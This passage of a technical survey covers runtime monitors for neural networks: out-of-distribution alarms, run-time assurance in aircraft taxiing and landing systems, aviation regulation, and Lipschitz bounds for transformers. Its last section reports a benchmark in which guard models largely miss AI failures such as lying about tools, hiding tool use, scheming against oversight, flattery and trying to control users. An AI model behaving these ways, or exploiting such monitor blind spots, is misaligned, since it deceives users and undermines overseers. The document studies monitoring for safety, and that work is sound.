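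| Method | Recall, 5 rays missing | Precision, 5 rays missing | Recall, noisy rays | Precision, noisy rays | Recall, 5 other vehicles | Precision, 5 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Fixed calibration | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

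The full method warned almost five steps ahead on average, and five steps was the longest warning possible. With five rays missing, nearly all the improvement in recall came from the new predictors, not the adaptive margin. The full method also raised more false alarms than prediction alone, and about two in five of its alarms were false when there were five other vehicles.

These results depend on information that a real car may lack. The monitor received the exact positions of the car, the walls and the other vehicles, so the missing rays affected the controller but not the monitor. On a real car, the same faulty sensor might supply both. The new predictors were also trained on simulated runs with the same fault, including crashes, and engineers could not safely collect such data on the road.

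### Where OOD alarms remain useful

Engineers operating a network often lack both the precise definition of danger that property-based monitoring needs and the correct answers needed to measure error detection. An out-of-distribution detector can still detect that the inputs have changed, even when nobody will learn for months whether the outputs were wrong. When an input belongs to a class that wasn't in the training data, the alarm may be the only warning, because none of the network's possible outputs is correct.

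An alarm also does not have to block the output. The system in the first example could use all its answers and save the 200 OOD inputs for people to label. It would lose none of the 120 correct answers, and engineers would gain data for retraining. But all 120 wrong answers would also stay in use, so this suits cases where an error does little harm.

Hodge and colleagues argue that OOD techniques are valuable throughout development, but they distinguish gaps in the data from errors that come from the model. Tuning training for the best overall score may produce a network that never learned one traffic sign, even though the data included it. An OOD detector cannot be expected to flag that sign, and collecting unfamiliar images will not fix the error.

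A system that must block errors can combine OOD scores with confidence scores. Yang Li and colleagues accept an output only if the input's OOD score and the network's confidence each pass a threshold. In the first example, suppose the confidence threshold also rejects 30 of the 40 errors on familiar inputs and 40 of the 760 correct answers. The combined monitor then catches 110 of the 120 errors instead of 80, but it rejects 160 correct answers instead of 120. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding an OOD score to confidence helped much more when the OOD images were very different from the training data than when they were similar, where it helped only slightly.

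## Monitors in aircraft runway and landing systems

A monitor's alarm makes an aircraft safer only if it leads to a safe response. Aviation engineers therefore design the monitor together with a fallback, and base their safety argument on the whole system rather than the network alone.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally run tests based on the requirements, then look for code that no test has executed, which may do something the requirements don't call for. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nothing in a neural network's code traces back to a requirement. Checking which code the tests executed doesn't help either, because a network performs much the same calculations on every input.

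### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance limits the harm an untrusted network can do. The network normally controls the aircraft, while a monitor checks whether the network can be relied on. If the check fails, a switch hands control to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. ASTM standard F3269 (2017) described this design for unmanned aircraft.

If the monitor always triggers the switch in time, and the fallback then keeps the aircraft safe, the system is safe whatever the network outputs. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the network. Cofer says the standard is meant to persuade the US aviation regulator to let manufacturers update the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

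The monitor must act before the aircraft breaks a safety rule, while the fallback can still succeed. An aircraft rolling towards the edge of a runway, for example, may still be on the runway when braking can no longer keep it there.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS also gives the aircraft's position. If the only possible monitor were another neural network, engineers would still have to verify a neural network.

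### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built its demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The system has to keep the aircraft on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network.

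| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the line by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | If both others are unavailable |

Errors in the GPS and inertial estimates build up over time. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the GPS estimate off by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor integrates acceleration twice to get a position, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 0.5 metres after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor measures the position afresh each time, so the system uses its measurements to correct the GPS estimate.

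A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It considers both the aircraft's current position and the place where it would stop if it braked now. A simplified version of the check on the stopping place is

y + e + v² · sin θ / (2a) < w,

where y is the distance from the centreline, e the monitor's possible error, v the speed, θ the angle at which the aircraft is heading away from the line, a the braking deceleration, and w the permitted distance.

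Suppose y is 2 metres, e is 1 metre, θ is 5 degrees, a is 2 metres per second squared and w is 6 metres. At 10 metres per second, the left side is 5.2 metres, leaving a margin of 0.8 metres. Slowing to 5 metres per second lowers the left side to 3.5 metres and raises the margin to 2.5 metres. SLOW also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall, which can prevent an unnecessary stop.

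A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Cofer uses this OOD monitor only to help decide whether the aircraft can resume after a SLOW or HALT command. A false OOD alarm therefore prolongs an interruption but does not cause one. If the monitor misses an OOD input, the position monitors still protect the aircraft.

Collins deliberately trained the networks badly. It trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can work, but a few runs cannot establish how often it would fail.

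Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. The AGREE tool checks contracts between components. Each contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The Resolute tool assembles the evidence into an assurance case. These proofs cover the decision logic, not the accuracy of the sensors. If the GPS monitor reports a possible error of 1 metre when the real error is 3 metres, a correct selector can still pass on a wrong position.

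### NASA's centreline tracking

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studies a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and adds a way to decide which of two networks should steer.

The analysis tool SYSAI first maps the conditions in which the system is safe. It runs a simulation, adds the result to a statistical model, and uses the model to choose the next simulation. Many of the simulations it chooses are near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another result is most informative. Choosing them well matters because each takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of four parameters would take 10,000 simulations, or about 500 hours.

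One of the two networks was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better on that side but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller tolerated their errors. He and Schumann also examined a training set in which the aircraft always taxied down the runway in a typical way. The set did not cover an aircraft entering the runway halfway along, so the designers would have to decide whether to add such data or exclude the situation from the operating domain.

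During operation, the monitor R2U2 checks requirements written in temporal logic, such as that the aircraft is never more than 2 metres off the centreline for longer than three seconds. If the active network fails a requirement, R2U2 uses SYSAI's results to check whether the other network would do better in the current conditions. If so, the switch activates that network. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Further rules keep the switch from jumping back and forth and make each transition smooth.

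Switching to another network can avoid a stop, but the evidence for trusting that network is statistical. R2U2 can evaluate a formula correctly and still select an unsuitable network if that network behaves differently on a real runway than in the simulator. R2U2 also never receives the aircraft's true position. An error in the active network's position estimate could hide the need to switch, so R2U2 also uses signals from the navigation system.

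### Three monitors for a landing system

Landing is harder because the aircraft cannot stop in midair. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Mathieu Dario and colleagues, tests three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during an approach.

- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and roll by at most 10 degrees.
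- An OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is wrong. It is a box monitor on the network's last layer, built only from correct detections.

Dario and colleagues used synthetic images, made with Google Earth Studio, from the public runway dataset LARD. They kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) that lay within the position and attitude limits. They trained the network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. Separating the images by runway matters because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would inflate the results.

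The test set contains 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. A prediction counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area they cover together, so some of these errors may be imprecise boxes rather than missed runways.

The first three columns of the table show what Dario and colleagues call the safety gain, the residual hazard and the availability cost, each as a share of all test images. The last column can be calculated from these three.

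| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

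Together the monitors rejected 48% of the errors. This is close to the roughly 51% they would have rejected if each had caught errors independently of the others, so they complement one another fairly well.

However, the three monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with the 9.7% the monitors removed. Accepted outputs were therefore only slightly more reliable than outputs without any monitor. The monitors nearly halve the hazard only if the fallback can safely handle the rejected images.

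About 78% of the images that the operating-domain monitor rejected had correct outputs, but there is still a reason to reject them. Engineers have no evidence that the network is safe outside its operating domain, so they cannot rely on it there.

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The operating-domain monitor could not detect these changes, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The next table shows four of the fifteen cases, again as shares of all images.

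| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Errors rejected, OOD | Correct outputs rejected, OOD | Errors rejected, box | Correct outputs rejected, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

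The OOD monitor caught every error on the noisy images by rejecting nearly all of them. Rejecting them may be the right response to a broken camera, but the monitor missed most errors under medium frosted blur.

The box monitor did worse than chance under heavy noise, rejecting 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because the monitor checks the network's values for each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when the network detects none.

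Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems. They tested the monitors on each image separately, so their results do not show how the monitors would perform over a whole landing approach.

### False alarms when trouble is rare

On most flights, OOD images would be much rarer than in these tests. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In a million frames, it would raise 95 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of the alarms would be real.

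With a 5% false positive rate, a monitor checking 30 camera frames per second would raise about 1.5 false alarms every second. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 80 seconds, so the monitor would raise around 120 false alarms per landing. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

Combining frames seems to solve the problem. A monitor could divide the video into ten-frame groups, each lasting a third of a second, and raise an alarm only if the detector flags at least eight frames in a group. If errors in different frames are independent, this monitor catches 98.8% of groups in which every frame is OOD and raises a false alarm on fewer than two in a billion ordinary groups, or about once in six and a half years of continuous operation.

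Successive frames show almost the same scene, however, so the detector's errors on them are not independent. Suppose 1% of the groups show something harmless, such as a wet runway, that makes the detector flag 95% of the frames. These groups would account for only about a fifth of the detector's false alarms on single frames, but they would make the combined monitor raise a false alarm on almost 1% of all groups, or about once every 34 seconds. If one group in 10,000 is OOD, only about 1% of the combined monitor's alarms would be real.

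Combining more frames would remove random flicker but not a false alarm that lasts as long as the runway is wet. The detector's misses are also correlated across frames. If it misses an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway in one frame, the vehicle will probably look much the same in the next nine. A sensor that measures something else, such as radar, can help more than extra frames from the same camera.

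### What the safety argument needs besides a detector

A safety case starts from the hazards of the whole system. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers work out how each machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard and derive safety requirements for that component. For a landing system, the hazard might be an aircraft that descends towards the wrong place. The monitor then needs limits on how often it may miss a dangerous error and how long it may take to respond, and an AUROC specifies neither limit.

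The argument also needs a defined operating domain, because its claims apply only within that domain. The domain in the landing study requires clear daylight and good weather, but LARD has no weather data for its synthetic images, so the monitor checked only position and attitude. A real system would need another way to detect fog, or its safety case would rely on an unchecked assumption of good weather.

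The monitor has to detect a problem early enough for the fallback to work. On a typical 3-degree descent at 70 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 3.7 metres of height each second. If it takes two seconds to respond to an alarm and then sinks another 15 metres before it starts to climb, an alarm below about 22 metres comes too late to keep it from touching the ground. Waiting for more frames makes an alarm more reliable but raises this minimum height.

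The fallback must also be safe in the state where it takes over. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but it can be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Climbing away from a failed approach requires enough fuel and a clear path. A fallback that navigates by GPS cannot help when the loss of GPS triggered the alarm.

Finally, the network and the monitor should not fail for the same reason. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 hours. If a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a dirty lens, an undetected error occurs about once in 9,200 hours. Collins combined its monitors so that one would be available as often as possible, but the combination also makes shared failures less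 likely, since a dirty lens does not affect GPS or inertial measurements.

Work on the safety case continues after approval. Hodge and colleagues say that the running system should log any evidence that would invalidate the safety case. Engineers also need a plan for each alarm that covers the immediate action, how to assess the cause, and how to correct it. An alarm that makes an aircraft abandon a landing may therefore also lead to new training data or a narrower operating domain.

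### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021. According to He and Schumann's summary of it, the agency asks manufacturers for measurable guarantees that a network will work on new data. Manufacturers also have to assess any optimisation, such as quantization, that might change the network's behaviour. If the evidence from development is insufficient, they have to add measures that reduce the remaining risk, which can include a monitor with a fallback.

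In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, EASA asks for evidence that the operating domain has no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, then checking the amount of data and the network's stability in each. A Lipschitz certificate can provide evidence of stability under small input changes, but not under large ones such as those caused by fog.

Filling these boxes with data is difficult. Six numbers describe the landing system's position and attitude. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives a million boxes, and the 6,410 training images could occupy at most 0.64% of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also points out that EASA requires a defined operating domain but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

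Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance on monitoring as two requirements. The system must supervise environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. These requirements correspond roughly to the operating-domain and OOD monitors in the landing study.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, September 2026) lists questions for regulators to ask about the limits of the intended operating domain, how the manufacturer verified robustness, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. Regulators should also ask how the organisation will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper sets no required detection rate or limit on false alarms. It says the amount of evidence should depend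 on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026.

EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). In those operations, the system may not be able to fall back on handing control to a pilot on board. The consultation closed on 12 August.

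The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also close to completing a joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) says that regulators are expected to accept it as a way to comply with the coming rules. Under the standard, engineers first design and validate the network, then implement and verify it on the flight hardware. The second stage matters for Lipschitz certificates because rounding on that hardware can make them false.

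EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025. The page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027.

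## Lipschitz bounds and out-of-distribution monitors for language models

Unlike the networks in the previous sections, which take inputs of a fixed size such as images or sensor readings, a language model reads text of varying length. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and predicts the next token. Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass information between tokens through self-attention. The product of spectral norms does not bound the Lipschitz constant of self-attention.

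### Why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weight that x_i gives to x_j grows with their dot product. In the simplest case, where each vector is a single number, the output is

f_i = Σ_j P_ij · x_j, where P_ij = exp(x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_i · x_k).

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Three numbers are enough to show why. Let x₁ = 0, x₂ = s and x₃ = −s. Because x₁ is zero, it gives all three numbers the same weight, so f₁ = 0. The slope of f₁ with respect to x₁ is then

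(1 + 2s²) / 3,

which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be as large as one likes, the slope has no upper limit. With s = 100, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 shifts more than 99.9% of the weight to x₂, and the output jumps from 0 to almost 100.

The problem is that self-attention multiplies inputs by each other, whereas a linear layer multiplies them by fixed weights. The exponential weighting, called softmax, does not cause the problem. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that its Lipschitz constant is ½.

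### Bounded inputs and altered layers

Self-attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if the length of its input vectors is bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that transformers normally rescale each vector before self-attention, which keeps its length below a limit set by the network's weights. They proved that the constant is then at most C · √n for a text of n tokens, where C depends on the weights and that limit. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n. Making a text 16 times as long would therefore roughly double the local constant, while the worst-case bound would quadruple.

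*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the lack of a global Lipschitz constant as a minor issue in practice, because real inputs are bounded. Bounded inputs ensure that a bound exists, but a monitor needs one small enough to be useful, and Kim and colleagues note that the constant can still be very large. The rescaling step can also magnify small differences. For example, dividing a number by its absolute value turns 0.001 into 1 and −0.001 into −1, which makes the difference between them 1,000 times larger. Programs usually add a small positive number to the divisor, which makes the bound finite but still large.

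Kim and colleagues changed the attention formula instead. In their version, the attention weight depends on the squared distance between two vectors, so distant vectors get little weight. In the example with s = 100, almost all of x₁'s attention weight falls on x₁ itself, and raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant for any given text length if the layer uses the same weight matrix for both vectors it compares.

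The change did little harm to accuracy in a small model that predicted text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best prediction error was 1.008 for the altered transformer and 1.017 for the ordinary one, which failed to train beyond 10 layers. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, to force the constant below 1, raised the best error to 1.029.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

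Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, bounded a whole transformer throughout training. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, removed the rescaling layers, and made the attention weights respond less strongly to dot products. They also changed how each block adds its result to its input x. In a network with N blocks, the output became

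(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x).

If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this average also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no matter how many blocks are stacked. But if ten blocks have a constant of 101, each multiplies the bound by 0.9 + 0.1 × 101 = 11, and together they multiply it by about 26 billion.

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of next tokens in Shakespeare's text. The results were much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on web text.

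| Limit on each matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

The last model matched the ordinary one only when trained on four times as much data. Its bound is also useless for certification. A margin of 10 divided by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³, while the smallest positive float32 number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate would cover only the original input.

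The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. But the size of these values doesn't limit how fast they change with the input, so measuring it cannot replace a tighter bound.

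### The billion-parameter certified models

In the paper on rounding errors, Murray mentions that Lipschitz certification has reached billion-parameter models, but these are image classifiers rather than language models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained them on ImageNet in *LipNeXt* and left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Their design instead moves some features to neighbouring positions in the image. It also uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of spectral norms is exactly 1 and no longer overestimates how much the linear layers can stretch a vector.

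The largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion parameters. At a radius of 0.141, it classified 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% were both correct and certified. A separate model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. They also caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used.

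### A small distance is not a small change of meaning

Even a tight bound would not settle what distance between texts means. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) shows that a transformer's output is Lipschitz in its word embeddings if their lengths are bounded. Similar embeddings then lead to similar predictions, but texts with similar embeddings can have opposite meanings. Embeddings largely reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts.

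The sentences "The aircraft may now land" and "The aircraft may not land" differ in one word but have opposite meanings. Suppose that replacing any word moves its embedding by 1. The Euclidean distance between the two sentences is then 1, while replacing 100 words of a longer text with synonyms gives a distance of √100 = 10. If distance is the largest change in any one embedding, as it is for Newhouse and colleagues, both distances are 1. Under both measures, the harmless rewording is at least as large a change as the one that reverses the meaning.

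A useful model has to respond differently to the sentence with "now" and the sentence with "not". If it were deciding whether the aircraft has permission to land, a certificate covering both sentences would prove that it gives the same answer to both, so one of the answers would be wrong. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore not always desirable for language, because the correct answer can change abruptly between neighbouring texts.

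Counting edits makes the distance between texts easier to interpret. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-authors that certifies text classifiers against a stated number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Such a guarantee suits a spam filter that should ignore a typing error, but a single edit can also change a text's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

Certifying a long answer is harder still, because the margin test covers only one predicted token at a time. A 500-token answer is certified to stay the same only if every token passes. If each token passed with 99% probability, independently of the others, only about 0.7% of such answers would be certified.

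### A benchmark for unfamiliar failures

Developers also worry about behaviour that can't be described by a distance between texts, such as a model lying to its user. Many therefore use a guard model, a second language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guard models recognise kinds of failure missing from their training, and whether OOD detectors help.

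Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. In their benchmark, MOOD, a failure counts as out-of-distribution if its defining property, such as lying about a failed function call, is absent from this training set. The property may still occur in the web text used to pretrain the underlying model. A language model searched a sample of the training set for each property and usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, most of them mistakenly.

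They compared four kinds of OOD score:

- **Ensemble:** the highest score from five guard models, which should rise when they disagree.
- **Perplexity:** how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the tokens in a new one.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** how far the guard model's internal values lie from those for safe training conversations, relative to their usual spread.
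- **Stated uncertainty:** a rating from a language model asked how sure it is that the conversation is acceptable.

The monitor adds a multiple of the OOD score to the guard model's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no OOD examples. They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger an alarm. The table shows the share of failures detected by monitors based on the language model Gemma 2 9B.

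| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming against oversight | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
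| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages than those in the table, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because theirs include familiar unsafe conversations. The gain is 6.9 percentage points by their averages and 7.9 by the table's. With a stricter threshold of 0.5%, their average rose only from 33.7% to 35.5%. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its five members mostly made the same mistakes.

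The detectors barely helped with insecure code or dishonesty about tools. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, which can hide one odd passage. If a model gives 199 tokens a probability of one half and one token a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises only from 2 to about 2.06. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the distinctions retained in the guard model's internal values, and Feng and colleagues suggest that these values lose distinctions that did not matter in training, as in feature collapse.

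Adding both detectors to a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times its size. Among models with both detectors, larger ones did not always score higher. Gemma 2 27B averaged 40.8%, below the 45.7% of the 9-billion-parameter version, possibly because the training settings did not suit the larger model.

More varied training helped at least as much as OOD detection. When Feng and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the remaining one, it detected 51.8% on average without an OOD detector. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve dishonesty about tools. The guard model still detected only 1.9% of the insecure code.

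### False alarms on harmless conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the monitors' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

If a service handled a million conversations a day and 2% were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis monitor would raise about 19,700 false alarms a day on those, twice as many as on all the others. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to its reference data lowered the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, or about 1,500 false alarms a day, without reducing average detection. But none of the unsafe test sets was in Swahili, so these results do not show whether the monitor would still detect harmful conversations in that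 language.

### What "in distribution" can mean for a language model

A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen Swahili, insecure code and descriptions of deception. If "in distribution" meant resembling that text, few inputs would be OOD, and many harmful ones would be in distribution. Developers would also struggle to check whether a conversation resembles anything among trillions of training tokens.

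Feng and colleagues use the later training data instead, arguing that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from this data. The low detection rates support this, since the guard models often missed the new failures despite their underlying models' broad knowledge. But the benchmark measures what is unfamiliar to the monitor. The monitored model may have been trained differently, so a conversation can be OOD for one and not for the other.

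A third option is to compare conversations with the system's intended use, as engineers compare flight conditions with an aircraft's operating domain. A bank could treat any conversation that isn't about banking as out of scope, even if the model handles it well. This is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask about anything.

The definition also has to cover the model's answers. In three of the seven test sets, the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts and only the answers were unusual, so a monitor that checked only the prompts would have had nothing to detect.

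Developers need to state which reference they chose and which property must be new, as MOOD does for each failure. Researchers can do this for a benchmark because they know what they left out. After release, nobody can list the properties of failures that have not yet occurred, so developers have to rely on an OOD score instead, which also responds to harmless novelties such as a new language.
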